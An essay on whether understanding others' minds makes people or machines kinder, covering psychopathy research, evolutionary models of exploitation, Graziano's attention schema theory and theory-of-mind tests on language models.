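Researchers have often used the prisoner's dilemma to test whether psychopathic people exploit others. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so a selfish player doesn't need to work out what the other is thinking.

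Predicting a partner's moves matters when the players meet repeatedly. Over ten rounds, a player who always defects earns 50 points from a partner who always cooperates, compared with 30 for always cooperating. But if the partner begins by cooperating and then copies the player's previous move, always defecting earns only 14 points, while always cooperating still earns 30. A selfish player therefore has to work out what kind of partner he has.

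*Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards* (Mokros, Menner and colleagues, 2008) reports that psychopathic offenders from high-security hospitals defected more often than healthy adults and earned more by it. However, they played against a computer simulation, so their earnings from defecting depended on how the simulated partner responded, and they didn't have to work out what a real person believed or wanted. *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths* (Noll, Endrass and colleagues) reports replicating the finding with professional bank traders, so this way of playing is not unique to psychopathic people.

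Human partners may be harder to exploit for long. In *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy* (Rilling, Glenn and colleagues, 2007), 30 people played repeatedly against human partners. Those with more psychopathic traits, especially the men, defected more often and were less likely to keep cooperating after both players had cooperated. Defecting against a cooperating partner wins 5 points instead of 3 for that round, but if the partner retaliates, the defector can soon end up with fewer points overall.

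Poor self-control, like low concern, could explain this. In an online game with 314 players, disinhibited players were worse at keeping cooperation going, though they cooperated about as much as others overall (Testori, Kempf and colleagues, *When Do Psychopathic Traits Affect Cooperative Behavior?*). The model assumes that people choose whatever they value most, but an impulsive player may defect even when he knows he will lose more than he gains.

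Other people high in psychopathic traits seem to choose more carefully whom they betray. PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* and Live Science's *Why It Pays to Be a Bit of a Psychopath* describe a study by Gervais and colleagues in which students met before playing a single round. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to defect against partners who had interrupted them or had little in common with them. Both made it less likely that they would see the partner again. Their partners were no more likely to expect betrayal from them than from anyone else.

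This is closer to the idea of a calculating exploiter, but the defectors were calculating what their partner was worth to them. For that they needed to notice an interruption or a lack of shared interests, which takes much less insight than working out a hidden belief. They may also have gone unsuspected more because defectors are hard to spot after a short acquaintance than because they were skilled at concealment.

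Whether psychopathic traits help in negotiation seems to depend on the kind of bargain. *Psychopathic personality traits predict competitive wins and cooperative losses in negotiation* (Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues, 2015) reported that people with more of these traits did better when success depended on competing and worse when it depended on cooperating. Two people dividing a fixed sum can only gain at each other's expense, so being willing to push hard is an advantage. But a landlord may care mostly about the length of a lease and a tenant mostly about the rent. Both will do better if each gives way on the point that matters less to them, which they can only do if they find out what the other wants.

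Even a selfish landlord would want to find out what his tenant wants, so low concern for others doesn't by itself explain why someone does badly in a cooperative negotiation. He may misread what the tenant wants, insist on winning every point, or seem so hostile that the tenant stops telling him anything. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking negotiators what they think the other side wants and checking their answers. If psychopathic negotiators answer correctly and still do badly, the problem is how they use the information.

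PsyPost's *Brain wave monitoring reveals how psychopathic traits disrupt trust* describes a further explanation, based on brain recordings from a trust experiment. The researchers think that people with high psychopathic traits know others expect them to cooperate, and make an effort to override the urge to do so. That would be a clear case of understanding without compliance. But this is an interpretation of electrical activity, and someone working hard to decide what to do could plausibly produce similar signals.

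### Whether someone unmoved by suffering fully understands it

In *Mindreading and the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Altruistic Motivation* (2001), the philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed that concern comes from a dedicated mechanism. When people recognise that someone is in distress, it produces an emotion that motivates them to help. This takes some mindreading, to recognise the distress, but people needn't imagine the situation from the other person's point of view. If the mechanism is weak or missing, someone could recognise distress and feel no urge to relieve it. Blair's account of psychopathy also separates perceiving distress from reacting to it, but it mainly explains what stops people from attacking rather than why they help.

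As evidence, Nichols notes that toddlers try to comfort people well before they can pass a false-belief test. He also discusses experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson in which participants watched someone apparently receiving electric shocks. Many of those who felt for her offered to take her place, even when they could have left. If they had only caught her distress, they could have ended it more easily by leaving, so they seem to have been concerned about her. Finally, Nichols argues that concern and skill can each occur without the other, because autistic children have difficulty taking perspectives but respond to distress, while psychopathic people take perspectives normally but lack concern.

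Other philosophers doubt that a person can fully understand suffering and remain unmoved. Antony Duff argued in *Psychopathy and Moral Understanding* (1977) that psychopathic people do not really understand the emotional and moral side of life, even if they can describe it. John McDowell argued more generally that a virtuous person sees a situation differently from someone who isn't moved to act well in it. On such a view, the widow's visitor is roughly like a colour-blind driver who knows which traffic light is red. The visitor knows that losing her savings will make the widow miserable, and he can use that fact correctly, but he does not fully understand it.

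In the model's terms, Nichols thinks that *w* is separate from understanding, while the opposing view implies that *w* rises as understanding deepens. On that view, a dealer who fully understood what a credulous buyer would go through after losing 10 would no longer be willing to lie.

The evidence from psychopathy supports Nichols less clearly than it seemed to in 2001, because later research has shown that psychopathic people are slightly worse at mindreading on average. But this deficit seems too small to explain their lack of concern. In Campos and colleagues' review, it was about half as large as the deficit in affective empathy, and many psychopathic people do well on mindreading tests. If understanding always brought concern, those who do well should care about as much as anyone else. Researchers could check this by measuring mindreading and concern in the same people.

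The other half of Nichols's contrast has held up better. The autistic boys in *Feeling, caring, knowing* had trouble interpreting the animated triangles but said they cared about victims much as comparison boys did. But this is only weak evidence against the opposing view, because boys who have trouble interpreting triangles may still fully understand that being hit hurts.

Defenders of the opposing view can reply that mindreading tests measure the wrong kind of understanding. Someone can choose the word "ashamed" to describe a picture of a pair of eyes without knowing what shame feels like. This reply is most convincing for fear. Callous boys expected to feel less of it, and prisoners who were more psychopathic were worse at recognising it in others. Someone who has seldom been afraid may well not know what fear is like for the person they are frightening.

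It is less convincing for pain. The highly psychopathic prisoners who responded strongly to imagining their own injuries presumably know what a crushed finger feels like, yet they responded weakly when the finger was someone else's. They may not apply this knowledge to other people unless told to, as Meffert and colleagues' experiment suggests. But nobody tested whether doing so made the offenders in that experiment kinder.

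Cruelty is harder to explain as a lack of understanding. A bully who enjoys making someone cry has to know what will hurt her, and if he learned that his remarks didn't bother her, he would try something else. Someone who gives up 60 points to leave a stranger with less must realise that the stranger would rather have more. If the only sign that such people don't *fully* understand is that the suffering doesn't move them, then the claim that they don't is true by definition, like the claim that bullies are socially incompetent because their aims are bad.

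The view is testable only if understanding can be measured without including being moved. Researchers could give psychopathic and other participants the same mild electric shock, then ask them to predict how much another person would pay to avoid it. Participants could check their predictions against that person's actual offer, then decide how much of their own money to give up to spare that person the shock. If the psychopathic participants predict as accurately as the others but give up less, they would seem to lack concern rather than understanding. If they underestimate how much the shock matters to the other person, and become more generous as their predictions improve, the opposing view would have much better support than it has now.

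## Why evolution could favour mindreading for both cooperation and exploitation

Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants. Accurately guessing what a neighbour is thinking can do that, whether the animal uses the guess to help the neighbour or to cheat him. The British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made one of the best-known arguments about how humans became so good at this, and he used it to explain why we are conscious.

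### Humphrey's inner eye

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, asked why apes can solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory when their lives in the wild seem easy. The gorillas he watched for two months had plenty of food, few predators and little to do. Even chimpanzees that fish for termites with sticks probably learn to do it by trial and error or by copying. He concluded that apes need their intelligence mainly for dealing with one another, because a rival, unlike a termite mound, changes his plans in response to yours, much as a chess player does. If outwitting others leads to having more offspring, each generation faces cleverer opponents than the last, a process Humphrey compared to a ratchet.

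In *Nature's Psychologists*, based on a 1977 lecture, Humphrey argued that intelligence alone would not be enough to predict others' behaviour, which depends on states such as hunger and fear that are hard to discover from outside. But an animal that can observe its own mind knows how these states connect events with actions. For example, it knows that going without food makes it hungry, and that hunger makes it look for something to eat. Since other members of its species work in much the same way, it can explain and predict their behaviour by analogy with its own. Humphrey thought that without being able to observe his own mind, he would be like a cryptographer trying to decipher a text in a completely unfamiliar language.

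Humphrey (1982), in *Consciousness*, imagines two kinds of early human competing. One kind studies behaviour only from outside, and might notice that people visit the larder about five hours after a meal. The other also looks inward, and so knows about hunger. Both can predict what people will do, but the introspective kind learns faster and predicts better, so it has more descendants. Humphrey (1987), in *The Uses of Consciousness*, a lecture that overlaps with his book *The Inner Eye* (1986), describes consciousness as an inner eye that looks at the brain instead of the world. This eye gives a simplified picture of the brain, because a report on individual nerve cells would not help anyone understand a neighbour.

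In the discussion printed with the 1977 lecture, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran objected that Humphrey had a theory of emotions rather than of consciousness. He argued that knowing pain first-hand may help someone deal with a person in pain, but that it makes no difference to someone dealing with a person who reports seeing red whether that person consciously sees the colour or merely reacts to it. Humphrey agreed that his theory explained emotions more easily than plain sensations.

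Humphrey also assumed that consciousness must have a function because it evolved. But some traits are by-products. Blood, for example, is red because of the molecule that carries oxygen, and the colour has no function. According to Korn Ferry's interview with him, *I've Been Told I'm Serving The Devil*, Humphrey later backed away from the idea that consciousness mainly serves social life. Self-observation could still help people read others even if consciousness evolved for some other reason.

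### Who gains from the prediction

Humphrey argues that the animal that makes the prediction gets the benefit. In his 1977 lecture, he calls this a "purely private use" of conscious experience and says that the other animal needn't have any feelings. Someone who imagined that the north pole of a magnet wanted to reach a south pole could predict magnets quite well, even though magnets don't want anything. Humphrey adds that the first conscious animal would have lived among unconscious ones, so its advantage can't have depended on sharing feelings with them. A method that works on magnets doesn't require concern for its object, so the argument gives no reason to expect better mindreaders to be kinder.

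In 1976 Humphrey wrote that social animals gain both from preserving their group and from "exploiting and out-manoeuvring others within it". His 1982 article uses two Shakespearean characters as examples of the new conscious mind, Iago, who destroys Othello by working on his jealousy, and Portia, who saves a man's life in court. His 1987 lecture says the "inner eye", his term for introspection, made possible compassion and trust as well as deviousness and double-crossing.

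Humphrey explained kindness separately, through sympathy, a tendency to make another's goals partly one's own. In his 1976 essay, he pointed out that social animals, unlike chess players, are not purely selfish, because they have sympathy. Sympathy is close to the weight *w* that a car dealer might put on his buyers' losses. Humphrey thought it was probably adaptive too, but that nobody had yet worked out its biology in detail.

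### Manipulators and sceptics

The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins centre their account on exploitation. They use "mindreading" to mean any ability to predict what another animal will do, so their argument also covers animals that have no concept of belief.

If dogs draw back their lips just before they bite, a dog that notices this in a rival can retreat in time. But once dogs retreat at the sight of teeth, a dog can win a bone by baring its teeth with no intention of biting. The others then do better if they can tell a bluff from a real threat, and bluffing dogs do better if they are more convincing. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, write that an animal tuned to read others gives a would-be manipulator "a key" to its nervous system.

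A fraud can exploit the victim's mindreading in the same way. The widow believes her visitor partly because he looks sad when he mentions her husband, and she infers that he misses him. She would be harder to deceive like this if she never drew conclusions from people's faces. The fraud might succeed even if the visitor were a mediocre mindreader himself.

Krebs and Dawkins thought that signals could serve cooperation as well as manipulation. As Noble summarises their view in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, conflicting interests lead to an arms race between manipulators and sceptics, in which signals take ever more effort, while shared interests lead to low-effort "conspiratorial whispers". For example, two people stalking a deer together can coordinate with a glance, but a rival might use a glance to mislead them.

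In 1988 the primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten published a collection called *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which reprinted Humphrey's 1976 essay. The title refers to the idea that primates became intelligent by competing and scheming within their groups, not to the personality trait that the Mach-IV measures. In one of their observations, a young baboon watched an adult female dig up a root and then screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased the female away, and he ate the root. Selection could favour this trick whether he wanted his mother to believe something false or had just learned that screaming near food sometimes gets him the food.

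*What Is It Like To Be Conscious?*, a Standpoint review of one of Humphrey's later books, places his theory in this tradition and describes insight into another person's mind as valuable for manipulating them. This is true, but Machiavellian intelligence also includes making allies, who must benefit from the alliance too.

### Partners who can choose

*The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (Mealey, 1995) summarises an explanation by the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer of how selection could favour real concern. In a single deal, a selfish person often does best by cheating. But people usually meet more than once, talk about each other and choose whom to deal with.

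Suppose that cheating a partner earns 4 points and dealing honestly earns 3. The cheat is ahead after one deal, but if everyone then avoids him, an honest person has 30 points after ten deals and the cheat still has 4. Cheating is still tempting each time, however. Frank and Hirshleifer suggest that emotions such as guilt and affection keep people to their bargains when calculation alone would not. Because these emotions are hard to hide or fake, they also help others judge who will be reliable.

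On this account, mindreading helps cooperators find each other. If others can tell who really cares about a partner, those who care will have more partners. Humphrey's argument explains the advantage of reading minds, and this one adds a reason why people may benefit from being kind when others can read their minds. People also benefit from looking kind, so here too an arms race can start between cheats and those who try to detect them.

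Shared goals give people another reason to read each other well. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has compared children with chimpanzees, is the leading proponent of the view that human social understanding developed largely for working together. If one hunter drives a deer towards another, he needs to know whether she has seen it, and she needs to guess which way he will send it. Both eat if they guess correctly, so neither gains by being hard to read. David Harper argued in 1991 that animal communication will evolve whenever both sides benefit from mindreading, according to the College of the Holy Cross' *Class Notes* on communication.

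The same hunters have opposed interests when they divide the meat. Humphrey's 1982 article similarly describes early hunter-gatherers as depending on one another for food, care and knowledge, which gave them new opportunities to outmanoeuvre each other. People who needed mindreading both to cooperate with their companions and to outmanoeuvre them are unlikely to have evolved a version that worked for only one of these purposes.

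### How exploiters could persist while staying rare

A simple model shows why exploitation can benefit exploiters without everyone becoming one. In the model, people meet in random pairs, and each is either a cooperator or an exploiter.

| | Meets a cooperator | Meets an exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator gets | 3 | -1 |
| Exploiter gets | 4 | -20 |

The loss of 20 might stand for a violent feud between two people who each tried to cheat the other. If *p* is the share of exploiters, the average payoffs are

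- exploiter: 4(1 - *p*) - 20*p* = 4 - 24*p*;
- cooperator: 3(1 - *p*) - *p* = 3 - 4*p*.

Exploiters and cooperators have equal average payoffs when 20*p* = 1, which makes *p*, the share of exploiters, 5%. When only 1% are exploiters, they average 3.76 and cooperators average 2.96, so exploiters leave more descendants and become more common. When 10% are exploiters, they average 1.6 and cooperators average 2.6, so exploiters become rarer. The population therefore settles at 5% exploiters. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because how well a type does depends on how common it is.

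When 5% of the population are exploiters, everyone averages 2.8, including the exploiters. Everyone would get 3 if there were no exploiters, but such a population would not last, because a lone exploiter in it would get 4.

These payoffs are invented, so the 5% is not an estimate of how many exploiters to expect. Suppose exploiters learn to recognise each other half the time, and when they do, they keep apart and get nothing. Their average loss from meeting each other falls to 10, their share doubles to 10%, and everyone's average payoff drops to 2.6. Better mindreading helps each exploiter at first, but leaves them all worse off once there are more of them.

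If cooperators become better mindreaders instead, exploitation declines. Suppose that they recognise a share *d* of the exploiters they meet and walk away, so that both get nothing. The stable share of exploiters is then

*p* = (1 - 4*d*) / (20 - 3*d*).

If cooperators recognise one exploiter in ten, exploiters' share of the population falls from 5% to about 3%. If they recognise one in four, exploiters die out. A general improvement in mindreading could therefore increase or reduce exploitation, depending on whether it helped exploiters more than their targets.

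The result also doesn't require a distinct type of person who exploits others. If everyone cooperated in 19 encounters out of 20 and exploited in the other, the averages would be the same. Mealey, following the psychologist David Buss, lists several ways a population could maintain such a mixture. Genes might make some people exploiters for life, or everyone might switch between cooperating and exploiting at random. Everyone might exploit only when circumstances made it beneficial to them. Childhood experiences might also lead some people to cooperate and others to exploit, and genes might affect how strongly those experiences influence them.

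### Whether psychopathy is such a strategy

Mealey proposes that psychopathic people, whom she calls sociopaths, are the exploiters in a mixture like this. She puts them at 3% to 4% of men and under 1% of women, and distinguishes two routes to the condition. Primary sociopaths have an extreme inherited temperament and lack social emotions such as guilt. Mealey expects a small and fairly constant number of them in every culture. Secondary sociopaths have a weaker inherited tendency and turn to exploitation in response to how they grow up, so their number should vary with social conditions.

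Mealey has some evidence for the two routes. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 60% of the variation in repeated property crime. Adopted children who had both a criminal biological parent and a disturbed adoptive home were at far greater risk than the sum of the two separate risks. In a study by Satterfield, among lower-class boys, those with biological risk factors were seven times as likely to be arrested as comparison boys. Among middle- and upper-class boys, those with the risk factors were at least 25 times as likely. Mealey's explanation is that boys from comfortable homes rarely offend unless they have a strong inherited tendency, while poverty also leads boys without that tendency to offend.

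These findings are about how people become antisocial. They don't show that selection favoured it, since diseases can be highly heritable too. Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, called Mealey's evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and said she overinterpreted the genetic evidence. Crusio (2004), in *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, argued that at least one other hypothesis explains her data equally well. One could suppose that being fearless or insensitive to punishment might help people in moderation and harm them in excess, in which case psychopathic people would have inherited too much of a useful trait. Mealey's own claim that primary sociopaths lie at the extreme of a continuous range would also fit this hypothesis.

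Her argument also depends on treating a psychopathic person as a cheat in a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Construction of Sociobiological Explanations* gives this redescription as an example of how sociobiological explanations begin. The redescription fits the lying and lack of guilt better than the recklessness, which gets people into trouble even when they have nothing to gain.

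The rival view is that psychopathy is a disorder caused by something going wrong in development. Pullman and colleagues (2021) tested this with a meta-analysis of handedness. Disturbances in early brain development make people less likely to be right-handed, so if such disturbances cause psychopathy, psychopathic people should be right-handed less often than others. The pooled studies showed no such difference overall. This is evidence against one version of the disorder view, but a disorder could leave handedness unchanged if it began after handedness was established or involved other parts of the brain. The result also only weakly supports Mealey, because psychopathic people would be expected to show normal handedness if they had inherited too much of a useful trait.

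If selection had shaped psychopathic people to deceive, one would expect them to read minds at least as well as others. The slight deficit that Song and colleagues found is only mild evidence against this hypothesis, since exploitation can benefit the exploiter even with little skill. Psychopathic people's frequent imprisonment is also weak evidence against it, because prisons are too recent to have had much effect on human evolution. The most direct test would be to count surviving descendants and see whether psychopathic people have fewer, relative to other people, where psychopathy is more common. Without such results, Mealey's proposal remains possible but unproven.

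It also conflicts with Humphrey's argument, in his 1987 lecture, that if people with a radically different type of mind had ever appeared, evolution would quickly have eliminated them, because an unusual mind is a poor guide to other people's minds. A person who feels no guilt would misjudge others by expecting them to be as ruthless as he is, as cynics do. But others would also misjudge him, by assuming that his conscience will restrain him because theirs restrains them. If only one person in twenty is like him, experience will seldom correct them. A rare exploiter could gain more from being misread than he loses by misreading others.

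### Reading fear without feeling it

If people understand others through their own experience, those who feel little fear should be bad at recognising it. Humphrey's 1977 lecture comes close to predicting this, since he says that people must have had a feeling before they can attribute it to others. He suggests that parents frighten and hurt their children partly to teach them what such feelings are like. On a train to Cambridge, he had watched a woman keep telling her four-year-old daughter that she was not the girl's mother, until the girl cried.

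Dawel and colleagues found that more psychopathic people were worse at recognising both fear and positive emotions. Callous boys expected to feel less fear, which might explain the difficulty in recognising fear but can't explain the difficulty with positive emotions.

Humphrey's theory may not predict a large deficit. He says that one experience of a feeling is often enough to understand it, and nearly everyone has been frightened at some point. Mealey holds that sociopaths have basic emotions such as fear and lack only the social ones. Humphrey was also trying to explain how people predict each other's behaviour, which is different from naming an expression in a photograph.

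Researchers would learn more by measuring how much fear participants feel and asking them to predict what frightened people will do. For example, participants could predict whether a man trapped in a lift on Monday will take the stairs on Tuesday, and researchers could check the answers against what people in that situation did. If Humphrey is right, participants who feel little fear should do worse than others on these questions but about as well on similar questions about anger.

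A person who had never felt fear might still learn to predict it. Humphrey thought that a monkey that could use its eyes without any conscious sensation of sight would have trouble understanding that other monkeys see. In his reply to Ramachandran, he said that a person in this position might just take a long time to catch on. People who have been blind from birth do learn that others can see. Similarly, a fearless swindler could notice that frightened people agree to things quickly and stop asking questions. He would be like the early humans in Humphrey's 1982 story who studied behaviour only from outside.

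Skilled exploiters are therefore no evidence against the claim that self-observation helps people read minds. Some may read minds well without it, but it could still help other people. Other exploiters may use self-observation and not care about the people they understand.

The limited evidence suggests that people with little insight into their own feelings are worse at reading others, as the claim implies. In the studies by Sunahara and colleagues and by Al Aïn and colleagues, people who identified their own emotions more easily tended to do better on the tests. These are only correlations, and both abilities may depend on knowing the words for emotions. Children might also learn to recognise their own fear partly by seeing it in others, in which case mindreading would help self-observation.

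## Whether self-aware machines would be more cooperative

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, argues that machines will be dangerous unless they have something like consciousness. Like Humphrey, he thinks people's models of their own minds help them understand others. Humphrey thought this understanding made people better at both compassion and double-crossing, but Graziano expects it to make machines safer.

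### From attention to empathy

In *The Attention Schema Theory* (2017), Graziano explains his theory of consciousness to engineers. His case for conscious machines goes roughly like this:

1. The brain can't process everything in depth, so it strengthens some signals at the expense of others. This is attention.
2. Things are easier to control with a model of them. The brain has a simplified model of the body, which it uses to guide movement. Graziano proposes that it also has a simplified model of its own attention, the attention schema.
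3. The attention schema contains nothing about nerve cells. It describes attention as a kind of mental grip on things that has no physical properties. People who say they are aware of an apple are reporting what this model contains.
4. People apply the same kind of model to each other. Frank will sit in a chair, or get angry at a rude gesture, only if he is aware of it. Anyone who wants to predict Frank's behaviour therefore needs to know what he is aware of.
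5. A machine that can't attribute awareness to people can't treat them with care.

Graziano calls consciousness in this sense "the root of empathy" and writes that computers without it are sociopaths. He repeated the warning in a 2023 essay for The Wall Street Journal, *Without Consciousness, AIs Will Be Sociopaths*. Futurism quotes him as saying that humans without consciousness would be sociopaths too, because "we'd lack the tools for prosocial behavior". The essay also proposes testing whether computers are conscious by seeing if they can tell a human from another computer in conversation. This would test skill, which a program could also use to pick targets for fraud.

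According to PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, a summary of a podcast interview, Graziano thinks current language models have some pieces of consciousness but lack the stable, automatic self-models that people have. He still seems to believe that developers are building sociopathic machines, and that mindreading and self-modelling could make AI "genuinely cooperative rather than merely compliant".

Most of this argument is about prediction. *Attributing Awareness to Others* (Graziano, 2019) also describes the social use of the attention schema as reconstructing what others are attending to in order to predict what they will do. But knowing that Frank has noticed the last free chair doesn't give anyone a reason to leave it for him, and someone who wants it might use that knowledge to get there first. The abilities that support prosocial behaviour can also help people gain an advantage over others,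 so the conclusion about sociopaths needs a further reason to think that people who attribute awareness to others will care about them.

Graziano's theory of consciousness is disputed too. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that explaining why a model of attention would help to control attention does not explain why the model would lead people to report awareness. But Graziano's claim about safety could be true even if his theory is false, because it depends on whether machines that model their own and other people's attention behave better, not on whether they are conscious.

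### What psychopathic people show

Psychopathic people are an awkward case for Graziano because they are conscious and still exploit others. In 2017, he answered that sociopaths attribute awareness to themselves but are impaired at attributing it to others. In his view, they may know intellectually that other people have minds but don't perceive it automatically, so other people are like mechanical objects to them.

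This answer implies that self-awareness alone does not make anyone kinder. If the attention schema can fail to attribute awareness to others while still attributing it to oneself, engineers could give a machine a model of its own attention and still build a sociopath. Graziano accepts this and asks engineers to build machines that attribute awareness to people as well as to themselves.

The dot task is probably the best evidence for his description of psychopathic people. In that task, the avatar's view did not slow psychopathic prisoners when they judged their own view. The task suits his theory well because it concerns what someone else can see, which is closer to attention than beliefs are. But the result still needs replicating, and attention alone might explain it.

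Other findings fit his description less well. Graziano suggests that all social understanding depends on attributing awareness, so people with a serious impairment in this ability should be much worse at mindreading, but psychopathic people are only slightly worse than average. He could reply that they rely on intellectual knowledge instead, but that knowledge would then have to work nearly as well as automatic perception in most tests.

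Judging by Esperger and Bereczkei's picture task, Machiavellian people seem more inclined than most to think about other people's minds unprompted, yet they are also willing to manipulate those people. A bully who enjoys making a classmate cry must also see her as someone with feelings rather than as a mechanical object. So even automatic awareness of other minds does not appear to be enough for cooperation.

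### Whether it could still be necessary

Perhaps a weaker version of Graziano's claim is true, and attributing awareness to others is necessary but not sufficient for caring about them. This is partly true by definition, because nobody can care about a person's suffering without believing that the person can suffer. Cooperation requires much less. Flowers and the insects that pollinate them benefit each other, presumably without the flowers attributing awareness to the insects.

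Evidence that toddlers comfort people before they can pass a false-belief test does not refute the weaker claim, because a toddler who pats a crying adult may already take the adult to be aware of something unpleasant. The autistic boys who had trouble interpreting animated triangles but said they cared about victims may likewise have taken the victims to be aware of something unpleasant.

Brain injuries might provide a better test. Damage to the right temporoparietal junction can make people lose awareness of everything on their left, a condition called neglect. The region is also active when people attribute beliefs and emotions to others. Graziano thinks this overlap suggests that people use the same machinery to model their own awareness and other people's, though he says the region is still poorly understood. If he is right, some patients with this damage should have trouble tracking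 what others are aware of. If attributing awareness is necessary for concern, those with the most trouble should be less willing to help.

Researchers could test the claim more directly by training two machines to help people, identical except that only one has a model of what people are aware of, and then putting both in situations that their training didn't cover. The weaker claim would gain support if only the machine with the model kept helping. But even then, the model might be necessary for helping only because it provides information about people, which a machine could also use to harm them.

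### Agents trained to predict their own attention

In an artificial neural network, attention is a calculation that determines how strongly each part of the input affects the result. Transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, rely on it heavily. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, notes that on Graziano's theory such systems arguably already have half of what they need to be conscious. The missing half is a model of their own attention.

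Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, added an attention schema to agents that moved around simple two-dimensional worlds. In one task, the agents had to avoid randomly moving ghosts, and in the other, two agents cleaned a maze. The schema was a small network that carried information from one moment to the next. It learned to predict the output of the agent's attention and could switch parts of that attention off.

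Agents with this design did better than agents with four alternative designs, including one with no extra network and one whose extra network ran alongside attention without controlling it. But Liu and colleagues call their results preliminary and the advantages marginal. The rewards were also shared. In the ghost task, each agent lost points for every ghost that any agent could see, so a ghost that only its partner could see lowered its score as much as one it could see itself.

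Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, adapted this design to test whether an attention schema helps networks understand each other. They first trained networks to sort photographs into categories such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks were also trained to predict their own attention, which counted for 5% of their training objective. The researchers then recorded the networks' attention and made a shuffled copy of each record. Other networks, the receivers, were trained to tell the real records from the shuffled ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

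| Network that produced the records | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| With a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

An attention schema in the receiver raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the other network also had one, but by only 1.8 points when it did not, a difference small enough to be chance. A schema in the network that produced the records raised accuracy by 18 to 26 points. The schema therefore mainly made a network easier to read. Farrell and colleagues think that a network that learns to predict itself also becomes more regular. They cite earlier work by Premakumar and colleagues in which networks became simpler when they learned to predict their own internal states.

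The result may instead come from a filter that set some attention values to zero, which affected only the records from networks with a schema. Shuffling might obviously disturb the pattern of zeros, and receivers could have learned to detect that. Researchers could check this by testing networks that have the filter but were never trained to predict their own attention.

Farrell and colleagues checked whether having a schema made networks better in general. Networks with a schema were no better at sorting photographs, or at learning to sort new kinds of photograph, so the benefit seems specific to judging attention.

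The last experiment tested cooperation. Two networks coloured in a picture together, and on each turn they chose pixels without knowing which ones the other was choosing. Both received the same reward. If *n* is the number of new pixels they coloured on a turn and *m* is the number that both of them chose, the reward was

0.5*n* / (1 + 1.7*m*).

A pair that coloured 100 new pixels without overlapping would receive 50. If they overlapped on one pixel, they would receive 18.5. Each network therefore did best by predicting where its partner would go and avoiding those pixels.

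| Team | Average reward | Average overlap in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks with a schema | 2.04 | 54.5 |
| One with and one without | 1.91 | 54.9 |
| Neither with a schema | 1.76 | 57.8 |

Teams with two schemas earned about 16% more than teams with none. This is evidence of better coordination but not of greater goodwill, because the researchers gave both networks in a team a shared reward, which made their interests identical. In the model of choice where people put a weight *w* on someone else's payoff, the shared reward amounts to setting *w* to 1. Teams without a schema also cooperated, but less efficiently.

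If each network had instead earned points for its own pixels, one that could predict where its partner would go next might have gone there first. The network with a schema might also have lost out. In the mixed teams, it coloured few pixels while its partner coloured more and more, apparently because the partner had learned to predict it. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that being easy to understand is probably a disadvantage in competition.

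An AI system that is easy to predict could still be safer, however it treats its competitors, because people could see what it was about to do. But the receivers in these experiments were networks, and it isn't clear that people would find the records any easier to interpret.

AE Studio, a company that helped fund the study, says in its essay *What's Consciousness?* that it hopes research on prosocial AI will produce a superintelligence "inclined to cooperate rather than exploit". Testing that would require agents with something to gain by exploiting each other, and later work doesn't seem to have tried it. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) built a schema into transformers to help them manage their own attention across several tasks and resist misleading inputs, but did not test how the transformers treated others.

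*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) studies agents that are meant to coordinate with partners they have never trained with. Each agent receives a map of what its partner was just attending to, so it doesn't have to work this out itself. The training also rewards both agents for focusing on the same objects, and the aim is again better coordination.

### Language models as mindreaders

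Researchers have given current language models many of the tests that psychologists devised for people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the debate over the results to Michal Kosinski, who reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic mindreading tests without any training for them. Critics replied that the tests and their answers were common in the models' training text. On one harder test, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance.

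Models may also fail for reasons that have little to do with mindreading. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 passed a standard second-order false-belief test but failed some altered versions. In some altered tests, the container is transparent, so the character can see what is inside. A model that has only read about transparent containers may answer wrongly because it does not understand transparency, even if it can keep track of beliefs.

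Later tests are broader. *CogToM* (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 questions of 46 types, and concluded that the models' mindreading differs fundamentally from people's. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes another criticism, that most tests measure only "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict behaviour from beliefs stated in a story. They leave out "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a particular partner during an interaction. Exploiting someone mostly requires the functional kind.

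Even in a written test, a language model can identify what someone believes without working out what follows from that belief. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, used short stories with three questions each. For example, if a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, the questions would be whether she knows it is sour, whether she will buy it, and whether buying it would be reasonable. Each question has two possible answers.

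| Question | Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy |
|---|---|
| What the character knows | 99.4% |
| What the character will do | 28.9% |
| Whether the behaviour is reasonable | 26.2% |

The model mostly chose the wrong answer, as if the shopper knew about the milk. Guessing would have produced 50%, so the model was not simply confused about behaviour. A child who says that Maxi will look in the green cupboard makes the same kind of mistake, except that this model could also correctly identify that the character did not know.

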